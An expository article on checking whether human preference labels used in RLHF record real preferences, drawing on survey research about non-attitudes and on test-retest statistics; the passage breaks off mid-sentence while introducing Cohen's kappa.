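# Testing whether human feedback labels record real preferences before training on them

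## What a preference label is assumed to record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model produces plausible continuations, including rude, false and dangerous ones. Developers pay annotators to compare or rate the model's responses, then adjust the model to produce more of what the annotators favoured. Each recorded choice or rating is a preference label, and developers usually treat it as a record of a preference the annotator holds. Survey researchers and psychologists have found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view while answering. If annotators do the same, some labels record something other than a preference, and developers would want to identify those labels before training on them.

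### From one click to a tuned model

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, compares two poems that commercial models wrote when asked for a few lines about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is in neat rhymed couplets, while Poem B is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. There is no answer key for such a pair. Suppose an annotator reads both and clicks on B.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the pipeline into four steps, starting with the annotator's click. Second, if several annotators judged the same pair, the developers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Fourth, they have the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more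 likely. No annotator has read these new responses. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, so it depends on the labels just as much.

The click may also leave out part of the annotator's opinion, or record a preference the annotator didn't have. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. The researchers reduced the eight points to a binary signal for training. An annotator who liked both poems equally, or had no opinion about poems, still had to pick one, and the reduced label looks the same as one from someone who loves loose verse.

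To turn clicks into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two poems, then

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A).

The symbol σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the poems have equal scores, B has an even chance of being chosen. If B leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The same formula follows from assuming that each poem has a fixed worth to the annotator, that random noise with a particular distribution is added to each worth at the moment of choosing, and that the annotator picks the poem with the larger total. Under these assumptions, every label is a noisy measurement of an underlying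 preference, and the formula has no term for an annotator who doesn't have a preference.

Different sets of preferences can produce the same label counts. Suppose that 100 annotators see the goldfish poems and 80 choose B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. All 100 annotators might prefer B, each with a one-in-five chance of choosing A by mistake. Or 60 might firmly prefer B while the other 40 have no preference and click at random, 20 each way. The counts and the fitted gap are the same in both cases. Clicks from people without a preference also don't always cancel out. If those 40 always choose the poem on the left, B gets 100 votes when it is on the left and 60 when it is on the right, and the reward model learns partly from the layout.

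Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, write that training on preference labels assumes that each person has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Researchers in "pluralistic alignment", who try to build models that respect differing values, already dispute the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues partly dispute the first two. They expect the assumptions to hold reasonably well where annotators share an understanding of the criterion, already have stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions, but judgments about political neutrality, offensiveness or emotional support are more doubtful.

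Lambert is more critical, drawing on economics. The standard justification for putting a person's preferences on a single scale is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to people whose preferences are complete, free of cycles and consistent in certain other respects. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. That is a reason to distrust the theorem's guarantee, but a single scale can still be a useful approximation, and we can measure how good it is.

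### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds.

A genuine preference is a view that the annotator holds and would express again under equivalent conditions, apart from occasional mistakes. For example, someone who takes coffee without sugar will say so today and again next month, even if they once pick up a sweetened cup by mistake.

A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, a diner asked whether a restaurant is good will probably judge it by the food if asked during the meal, but may judge it by the price if asked when the bill arrives. Both answers reflect things the diner cares about, so each carries some information, but neither reliably predicts what the diner would say in another setting.

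Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view on the question. If a pollster asks a passer-by whether the county should merge its drainage boards, the passer-by may say yes to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews.

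A measurement artifact is an answer that reflects the task, the scale or the interface, or a misreading of them. For example, if a hotel guest thinks 1 is the top mark and gives a 1 to a stay they enjoyed, the form records the opposite of their real preference.

Only some of these answers are preferences, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the question of whether labels are valid comes logically before the question of how to combine them. Every rule for combining labels takes preferences as its input, whether it counts a majority, protects a minority or fits a separate reward model to each person. Suppose two annotators disagree about the goldfish. If both have real tastes in verse, a developer might reasonably build a model that serves each of them. If one was clicking at random, the same personalised model would fit one annotator's taste and the other's random clicks, and its designers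 would wrongly describe the result as respecting diversity. Hiring more annotators does not show whether the two have a real difference in taste.

Statisticians could object that the Bradley-Terry model can already be extended with a reliability parameter for each annotator or a difficulty parameter for each item, which might account for any irregularities in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions exist but reply that different kinds of answer need different remedies, because a non-attitude gives a developer no information about values, while a constructed preference gives some as long as the framing stays fixed. The objection is stronger than they allow for an annotator who clicks at random throughout, since a reliability parameter would discount that person's labels almost to nothing. But one number per person can't represent someone who has firm views on rudeness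 and none on goldfish poems. A separate number for each person on each item could, but it can't be estimated from a single click.

### Why a single answer cannot reveal its kind

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the four kinds overlap. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap most, and the researchers distinguish them by content. A routine greeting gives an annotator hardly anything to have a preference about, while a neutral reply to a contentious question can reasonably seem balanced to the same person one day and evasive another. The researchers concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data, so the classification is a matter of interpretation. It is equally hard to say where genuine preference begins. An annotator who picks B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference of measurable strength, and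 Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible.

One answer is not enough to identify even the clear cases. In Ghafouri and colleagues' notation, r(x, c) is an annotator's answer to item x under conditions c, which include the time, the wording, the order of the responses and the instructions. The preference behind the answer is θ, which may favour either response or be empty, written ∅. A typical dataset contains only r(x, c) for one value of c. The click on poem B is then equally compatible with a settled liking for loose verse, a joke that seemed funny because the previous three poems were solemn, a wish to finish the batch, and a slip of the mouse. Narrowing these down requires holding x fixed, changing c and checking whether r changes.

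Hardly anyone collects data this way. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items, varied wordings and records of when each answer came in, and that annotators rarely see the same output twice. Their own experiments use PRISM and PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, which both happen to contain near-duplicates rated by the same person. In PRISM, one annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

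Each kind of missing data rules out a different check. Unless annotators label the same pair more than once, nobody can measure how stable their choices are. Without timestamps, nobody can tell a change of mind over a month from carelessness within an hour. Without different wordings of the same content, nobody can separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of content. If the publisher releases only a majority label for each pair, outsiders cannot compare an annotator's labels with each other.

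The economics of collecting labels partly explain the gaps. A developer who pays for a repeated item gets no new prompt or response for the money. Lambert describes a typical preference data contract as costing around half a million dollars and delivering weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data discarded. Developers also want labels on responses from their current family of models, so older comparisons lose value quickly. A team that doubts its labels after the contract ends would have to find the same annotators and ask them about output from a model it has since replaced. Outsiders have even more difficulty checking labels because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In practice, developers therefore have to include the checks in the collection plan from the start.

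### What the label is for

Whether a changed answer is a problem depends on why the developer asked. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who have opinions about good responses but no time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels. Under the extension model, the designers may overrule an annotator at any time. If an annotator changes an answer, at most one version matches what the designers think, and they can find out which by judging the case themselves. Retesting annotators matters less here than comparing them with the designers, because an annotator can give the same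 wrong answer every time, though it would be prudent to retest the designers too.

In the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they did not already know. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant in this model. The researchers there mostly let workers interpret those two words as they saw fit. Giving less weight to an annotator who wavers makes sense on a question of fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, because wavering suggests the annotator is less reliable. It can be a mistake when the question is what a community finds offensive. The community may have no settled view, in which case wavering answers are accurate evidence of that, and a developer who removes the annotators who waver will report more conviction than the community has.

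The authority model gives annotators a say because they represent other people, as members of a jury or legislature do. Coyne cites "jury learning", a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups' judgments decide a classifier's output, and in what proportions. Voters who change their minds keep their votes, so inconsistency alone is a poor reason to remove anyone from such a panel. But an annotator who misread the scale and recorded B when they meant A has not exercised any authority, and correcting the label serves that annotator. Measurement artifacts like this are worth removing under all three models. Constructed preferences are not worth removing under all of them, and under the authority model, neither is every non-attitude.

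Coyne does not discuss retesting, but his criticism of vague instructions suggests a source of inconsistency that has little to do with the annotators. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify by whose standard. A conscientious worker might apply company policy to one item and personal judgment to the next. Coyne thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree with one another, and it could equally make one annotator's labels inconsistent over time. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own role for the annotator: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for political controversies. Developers would then also know which inconsistencies to worry about.

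### Human labels in 2026

The large laboratories still collect such judgments. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text and other media, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google also sells preference tuning as a service, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune a model on prompts that each come with a preferred and a dispreferred response. None of these passages gives the amount of human data or its weight in training, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

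One objection is that the quality of human labels may hardly matter if AI models now do much of the judging. Developers can have one language model rank another's responses, and Coyne reports that early studies found this worked about as well as human ranking on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this approach, the judging model applies written principles that people have chosen. When a program can check the answer, as with many math problems, developers don't need a judge of preferences.

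Ghafouri and colleagues answer that AI judges inherit the flaws of human labels, because researchers validate the judges by their agreement with people. If people's answers on some kind of content are non-attitudes, high agreement with those answers is no evidence that a judge tracks real preferences. This argument is persuasive for a judge trained or selected on human labels. It is weaker for one that works from a written constitution, though somebody still has to endorse the principles. Ghafouri and colleagues consider "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" logically equivalent, but point out that the two may get different levels of support. They add that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Automatic checking narrows the problem more than either kind of AI judge does, because it takes over the questions that have a right answer.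 It still leaves tone, offence, political balance and similar matters to human judgment, direct or second-hand, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's answers to be least stable on these.

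## What repeated answers can and cannot reveal

A researcher who suspects that an answer doesn't reflect a real view can ask the same person the same question again. Philip Converse had such data from a University of Michigan panel survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had picked sides at random. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, gives the correlations between answers two years apart as roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier answers predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict them. Party loyalties were much steadier over the same years.

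Converse had two reasons to doubt that people had really changed their minds. First, the share of the public on each side hardly moved, so changes in the two directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Second, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had revised their opinions gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random.

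If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. Those who stayed on one side include both people with fixed opinions and guessers who gave the same answer twice by chance. For a question about leaving things like housing and electric power to private business, Converse predicted a correlation of 0 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest, and found 0.004 and 0.49. The model fit other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. The model implies that less than a fifth of the electorate had a stable opinion on housing and power.

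Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone may firmly want power stations to be public and housebuilders to be private, but a single question about both forces them to think about one or the other, and their choice may change each time. Achen estimated how much error such vagueness produced, corrected for it, and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Achen also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that divides the public into those with opinions and those without.

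Converse had already offered some evidence that vague wording doesn't fully explain unstable answers. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave considerably more stable answers to the standard question on it. Everyone was asked the same question, so its wording can't have been hopelessly vague. Converse also estimated that 18 congressmen in 20 would take the same side after two years, but this comparison is weaker. Smith points out that Converse had no repeat interviews with the politicians, and Achen notes that their questions were worded differently.

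Other evidence of non-attitudes doesn't depend on asking twice. Smith reports that when interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an option, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment with a question about being liberal or conservative, it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Presumably many of those people would otherwise have given an opinion. Smith nevertheless thinks the black-and-white model divides people too sharply, because some have no idea what a question refers to, some have weak or confused thoughts about it, and others have a settled view.

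Later evidence on political opinions mostly supports Converse. If vague wording causes the instability, well-informed and ill-informed people should give about equally unstable answers. Researchers who compared people by their general political knowledge got mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, instead compared people by whether they knew which candidate or party stood further to the left on the issue in question. Using an American panel, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between the two averages was 0.88 among people who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. They conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. On most issues, the people who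 gave stable answers also agreed with their own party, so some of them may have been repeating its position.

These percentages may not carry over to annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Researchers have also measured annotators' retest agreement separately. But the statistical problem Converse and Achen disagreed about is the same in both settings.

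### Two explanations for 68% agreement

Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs of responses twice, with no ties allowed, and choose the same response both times for 680 pairs. Retest agreement is then 68%.

The annotators might have a fixed preference on 360 of the 1,000 pairs and answer at random on the other 640. Half of the random answers match by chance, which adds 320 matching pairs to the 360 and makes 68%. Or they might have a real preference on every pair but click on the wrong response 20% of the time. Then they choose correctly both times on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly both times on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which also makes 68%.

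Which account is right matters to a developer who keeps only the 680 pairs with matching answers. Under the coin-flip account, 320 of those labels (47%) are guesses, whereas under the slip account, 94% of them record the annotator's real preference.

Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two accounts. The coin-flip account predicts that all three answers will match on 52% of pairs, which is the fixed 36% plus a quarter of the remaining 64%. The slip account also predicts 52%, because 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. Any account in which two answers disagree 32% of the time must give the same figure. When three answers to a two-way choice are not all the same, exactly two of the three comparisons between them show a disagreement. If each comparison shows a disagreement 32% of the time, there are on average 0.96 disagreements per pair of responses, so 48% of the pairs must have mixed answers.

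The same arithmetic weakens Converse's test. On either account, annotators who gave two different answers are as likely to repeat the first as the second when asked a third time, and those who gave the same answer twice give it again 76% of the time. The close fit on housing and power is therefore good evidence against gradual changes of mind. But, at least for a two-way choice like this one, it can't show whether the randomness came from people without opinions or from people whose opinions the question captured badly. Converse argued that the answers could be explained without assuming intermediate probabilities, such as a 70% or 80% chance of agreeing, but in the example an 80% chance for everyone explains them equally well.

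A fourth asking separates the two accounts:

| Four answers to the same pair | 36% fixed, 64% coin flips | Real preferences, 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 44% | 41% |
| Three to one | 32% | 44% |
| Two to two | 24% | 15% |

Four coin flips can come out in 16 equally likely sequences, six of which have two heads and two tails, so under the coin-flip account we would expect an even split on 0.64 × 6/16 = 24% of pairs. If annotators have real preferences and slip 20% of the time, an even split requires exactly two slips, and the probability of that is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 15%. A developer would need about 150 pairs, each judged four times, to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

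Real annotators probably both guess and slip. Because the table's three rows must add up to 100%, asking four times gives only two independent figures. That is enough to estimate a share of guesses and a single slip rate, but no more. If slips are more common on some pairs than others, several combinations of guessing and slipping will fit the same figures. Political scientists have had some success with this approach. Freeder and colleagues cite analyses of four-wave panels by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, whose results fit Converse's account better than pure measurement error.

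No number of repetitions can distinguish an annotator who has no view from one who is perfectly torn, because both choose each response half the time. Converse suggested that a small change of wording would make the torn person favor one side, while someone with no view would keep answering at random.

### More pairs instead of more askings

Annotators would probably notice if they saw the same pair four times, and the developer would have to pay each time. Asking each annotator about more pairs, twice each, would work instead only if some annotators guess on every pair and the rest never guess.

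Suppose each annotator judges 50 pairs twice. If 36% of annotators have fixed preferences and 64% choose at random, those with fixed preferences will agree with themselves on all 50 pairs, and the rest will do so on about 25, give or take four. If everyone has real preferences but mistakenly picks the response they don't prefer 20% of the time, everyone will agree with themselves on about 34 pairs. The developer could easily distinguish these patterns and, in the first case, identify the annotators who were guessing.

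Now suppose that every annotator has fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and guesses at the rest, with a different set of pairs for each annotator. Each person's expected score is again 34 out of 50. The scores also vary around 34 by the same amount as if everyone had real preferences but sometimes slipped, because in both cases each pair has a 68% chance of a match. The developer therefore couldn't use these scores to tell which account is true, however many pairs each annotator labeled.

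If guessing instead depends on the content, the developer can pool many annotators' answers to the same pair. For example, hardly anyone has a view about two routine greetings, so self-agreement on that pair would be near 50% for all annotators. It would be near 100% on pairs where everyone has a firm preference.

Political surveys suggest that guessing depends partly on the person and partly on the subject. Converse examined eight issues and found over five times as many people with stable opinions on all of them as chance would produce, and a similar excess of people with stable opinions on none. But most people had stable opinions on some issues and not others, and the mix differed from person to person. Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers across issues, which rules out explanations such as age or general attentiveness. The same person was about 12 percentage points more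 likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it. If annotators are similar, a developer who gives each one a single score will catch those who guess at everything but miss a careful annotator's guesses about unfamiliar subjects. To find those guesses, the developer has to repeat the particular pairs more than twice or find another way to tell whether the annotator understands the subject.

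### Slips and changes of mind

The examples so far have assumed that nobody's preference really changes, but over weeks or months some will. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that data from only two points in time cannot separate systematic change from random fluctuation. Adding a third point makes this possible, given some assumptions.

Suppose an annotator rates the same 100 responses in January, February and March. Let r12 be the correlation between the January and February ratings, r23 between February and March, and r13 between January and March. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to use these correlations to separate reliability from stability. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the annotator's opinions rather than random error. Stability is the correlation between the opinions themselves at two times.

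Random error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change accumulates, so it lowers the January–March correlation most. Writing s12 and s23 for the stability over each month, Heise's model is

r12 = reliability × s12
r23 = reliability × s23
r13 = reliability × s12 × s23.

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities, which gives

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13
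stability from January to March = r13² / (r12 × r23).

If an annotator's ratings correlate at 0.60 between the first and second months (r12) and between the second and third (r23), and at 0.54 between the first and third (r13), reliability is 0.36/0.54, or about 0.67, and stability from the first month to the third is 0.81. This annotator's opinions shift slowly, and about a third of the variation in each month's ratings is noise. A second annotator with the same r12 and r23 but an r13 of 0.45 has a reliability of 0.80 and a stability of 0.56, so this annotator rates more precisely but changes opinion faster. A researcher with only the January and February ratings could not tell the two annotators apart, because r12 is 0.60 for both.

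The formulas depend on strong assumptions. Reliability must be the same each month, errors in different months must be unrelated, and March opinions must depend on January opinions only through February's. An annotator who remembers last month's ratings and repeats them, including the mistakes, will seem more reliable than they are. David and James Wiley, whom Achen cites, criticised the assumption of equal reliability and preferred to assume that the amount of error stays the same. Under their assumption, reliability rises if opinions become more varied, because the same error is then a smaller share of the total variation. The estimates are also sensitive to chance. With 100 responses, a correlation of this size typically varies by about 0.07 from sample to sample. If r13 were 0.50 instead of 0.54, stability would fall from 0.81 to 0.69.

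More seriously, the formulas can't show whether annotators hold any opinion at all. In the 68% example, if the choices divide evenly between the two options, the correlation between any two askings is 0.36 on either account. Heise's formulas then give a reliability of 0.36 and a stability of exactly 1. A developer might conclude that the annotators' preferences were noisy but perfectly stable, even though 64% of their answers could be coin flips. Converse's finding that four-year correlations were about as high as two-year ones leads to the same result. Freeder and colleagues avoid such models partly because such models attribute noise from any source to measurement error.

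The psychologist Michael Birnbaum approached the problem with "true-and-error" models. In these models, a person's true preference stays the same within a session but may change between sessions, and each answer has some chance of being a slip, so any disagreement within a session must come from slips. The researcher shows each pair twice in one session, with other questions in between, and twice more on another day.

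Suppose an annotator's two answers differ on 18% of pairs within a session and 34% of pairs across sessions. If e is the slip rate, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, so e is 10%. Where the true preference has stayed the same, slips would make answers from different sessions differ 18% of the time. Where it has reversed, the answers would differ 82% of the time, because they match only when exactly one of them is a slip. If c is the share of preferences that reversed between sessions, then 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c = 0.34, so c is 25%.

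Researchers have used these models to check whether people's choices are consistent. For example, someone might choose response A over B, B over C and then C over A. With a slip rate of 10%, a person with a consistent ranking of the three will still appear to choose in a circle like this 9% of the time. They will very rarely produce the same circle twice in one session, though, so repeating the comparisons shows whether the circle comes from their preferences or from slips.

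True-and-error models allow each pair its own slip rate, which makes sense because people slip more often on close comparisons. However, "true" here means only that the preference lasts for a session. An annotator might decide in one session that brevity matters most, apply that rule throughout, and favour thoroughness the following week. Their answers would agree within each session but differ between them, so the model would classify the difference as a change of true preference, although Ghafouri and colleagues would call both judgments constructed. If annotators guess at random on 64% of pairs, their answers will differ 32% of the time both within and between sessions. A model with one slip rate for all pairs would fit this result with a slip rate of 20% and no change in true preference. Repeating choices over two sessions therefore shows whether answers change within a session or between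 sessions, but the developer still needs the pattern across all four answers to tell guesses from slips.

### Steady averages from unsteady answers

A set of labels can be highly reliable as a whole even when each label is not. Suppose that several annotators rate the same responses and the correlation between any two annotators' ratings is ρ. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k annotators:

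reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Averaging the labels of k annotators keeps what they have in common and divides the variance of their independent errors by k. If ρ is 0.36, the average of two annotators has a reliability of 0.53, the average of 10 has 0.85, and the average of 100 has 0.98. With enough annotators, a developer can get a nearly perfectly repeatable ranking of responses from people who often contradict themselves. That may be enough to train one model on what annotators like in general, but not to fit a model to each person, because one person's labels can't be averaged with other people's.

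In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an advertisement to appear before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared these positions in pairs for 258 conversations, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without. They answered six questions about each comparison, including which version they preferred overall. The team then split the conversations at random into two halves, used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a score for each position from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. To correct for using only half the data in each estimate, they applied the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2, 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Over 100 random splits, the corrected reliability was between 0.952 and 0.999, depending on the question. For overall preference, it was 0.975 with the sponsorship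 label and 0.966 without.

Each of these correlations compares only four average scores, one for each position, with four others. Ai and colleagues present them as a test of the aggregate, and they do not describe individual annotators. The dataset contains 18,576 judgments, which is exactly one for each of six questions about each of six comparisons per conversation, in two labelling conditions, across 258 conversations. Nobody can therefore calculate from it how often an annotator would repeat a choice. Single judgments were much harder to predict than the averages. The most accurate AI judge the researchers tested, a small model they had trained on these annotators' other choices, matched 51% of new labels with the sponsorship marking and 56% without it, where the options were A, B or a tie. The annotators' slips, their differing tastes and the model's weaknesses could all have contributed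 to that result, and only repeated judgments would show how much of it is due to slips.

Averaging can also make it harder to see where noise came from. In the 1972–76 panel, Freeder and colleagues found that the four-year correlation rose from 0.43 for single questions to 0.61 when they averaged four questions. They argue that averaging cancels random variation of every kind, whether it comes from a vague question, whatever considerations come to mind, or ignorance of the subject. Such increases are therefore weak evidence for the earlier view that people have stable opinions which badly worded questions obscure. Adding questions made the answers of knowledgeable people noticeably more stable but did little for people who couldn't place the candidates on any of the issues, because averaging can recover a faint opinion but can't create one. In a later panel with 25 economic questions, the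 correlation reached 0.86 for the fifth of people who knew most about politics and only 0.52 for the fifth who knew least.

Averaging more ratings does not remove errors that annotators share. Suppose that on a 100-point scale every annotator gives long responses five points more than they deserve, and that each rating also contains an independent error of about 20 points. Averaging 100 annotators' ratings of a response reduces the independent error to about two points, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2, but the five extra points for length remain. Those points also count towards reliability, because any two groups of annotators will add them to the same responses.

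Ai and colleagues guarded against one shared bias by showing the two versions in random order and including a term in their model for any tendency to favour the version shown first. Other biases could go undetected in their split-half test because they divided the conversations rather than the annotators, so the same 12 people could contribute to both halves. If these university students and researchers find an advertisement at the top of an answer more annoying than most users would, both halves will show it. Comparing six annotators with the other six would reveal individual quirks, but not a taste all 12 share.

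Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the same point about agreement between annotators, which developers commonly use as their main sign of quality. Annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, or because ambiguous instructions led them to the same mistake. A retest is no better at finding such errors, since an annotator who adds five points for length today will probably add them again next month. To measure the effect of length, a researcher has to change the length of a response while keeping its content the same.

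## Asking the same question again later

A retest shows how many labels would have been different on another day, but very few researchers have run one. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56, or less than 0.07%, that report how often annotators agree with themselves. The researchers acknowledge that many of the other papers have no annotators, so the rate is higher among papers that could have reported this figure. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation. Authors who explain why they repeated items usually cite quality control, and none of the 56 papers suggests that an inconsistent answer might itself be informative.

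### Choosing and hiding the repeats

A developer first has to decide which items to repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend drawing them at random, separately for each type of content if the content varies a lot. The developer can then estimate how repeatable the labels are across the whole dataset. Repeating only the pairs that annotators disagreed about would probably give a lower figure. That figure would help the developer decide what to do with those pairs, but it would misrepresent the whole dataset.

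Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's work, with at least 15–20 repeated items per person. In their cost example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each annotator then repeats 100 items, which is enough to estimate that person's retest agreement to within about 9 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for 20 repeats. If a developer gives each annotator 20 repeated two-way choices and requires at least 13 to match, about 13% of people who click at random would pass, and about 10% of people who repeat three-quarters of their choices in the long run would fail. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to catch most random clickers, but too few to rank ordinary annotators.

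The second showing should differ from the first only in time. If the developer also changes the question, the instructions, the scale or the position of the responses, a new answer may be a reaction to that change. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were overall, then rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form in a second round. One pair scored 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. If the second round were mistaken for a retest, these scores would look inconsistent, but the annotators were answering different questions. When the positions stay fixed, someone who always clicks on the left-hand response gets a perfect retest score, so the developer also needs a separate check that swaps the order.

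Annotators should not see their earlier answers, and preferably should not notice that an item is a repeat, since some would try to reproduce what they said before. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings and, where possible, showing the repeat in a different session.

### How long to wait

Hiding the earlier answers doesn't stop annotators from remembering them. Let m be the share of items on which an annotator recalls the first answer and repeats it, and let a be the share of the remaining items on which the two answers match anyway. Then

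retest agreement = m + (1 − m)a.

An annotator who guesses on every two-way choice, and remembers none of their guesses, will repeat their earlier answer 50% of the time by chance. If they remember and repeat 40% of their guesses, their retest agreement rises to 70%, and they look like someone with real but unsteady preferences. Memory also distorts comparisons between types of content, because some are easier to remember. After an hour, an annotator will probably recognise a joke about a goldfish but not one polite greeting among dozens.

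A longer gap weakens memory, but researchers often don't leave one. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 give too little information to work out the interval, and most of the others describe repeats within the same session. The longer gaps range from a few minutes to a year. Two teams compared intervals and found that agreement fell as the interval grew. In 2010, Li and colleagues asked annotators to match the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, and repeated the task after one week, two weeks or a month. In 2017, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated ratings after gaps of a few minutes to a few days.

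Agreement may fall this way because annotators forget their first answers or because they change how they judge. The longer interval gives the more accurate figure if they are forgetting, but it understates how consistent they were during labelling if their judgement is changing. Agreement should level off once annotators have forgotten their first answers, whereas continuing changes in judgement would keep lowering it. Li and colleagues found a steady decline over a month. Few people can have remembered individual word matches for that long, so forgetting is probably not the whole explanation.

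Annotators may also get better at the task. After a few hundred comparisons, someone may notice that long, confident responses often contain mistakes and start rating them lower. Their early and late labels will then differ, but the late ones are more useful to a developer who wants accurate judgments, so throwing out both would be a waste.

The direction of the changes helps reveal learning. If an annotator reverses 100 choices while their standards stay the same, about 50 should move towards the longer response and 50 towards the shorter one. A split of 80 to 20 in favour of shorter responses would mean that the standards had shifted. Converse reasoned similarly about the American public, whose individual changes of side cancelled out almost exactly. The split alone can't show whether the annotator has learned something or is just tired. Questions with known answers would help distinguish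 the two, because learning should raise accuracy and fatigue should lower it. A third session would also help, because people who learn mostly at the beginning will agree with themselves more between the second and third sessions than between the first and second.

Abercrombie and colleagues used a two-week interval in their own experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend one to two weeks for the most thorough version of their checks, in which the same annotators redo 20–30% of the items. Neither group based its choice on measurements of how quickly people forget comparisons of chatbot responses.

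### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of repeated items that the annotator answers the same way both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a score near 50% on two-way choices probably means the annotator is guessing.

That benchmark only works if the annotator uses both labels about equally often. Suppose someone marks 90% of posts as inoffensive, entirely at random. Two of their answers to the same post will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

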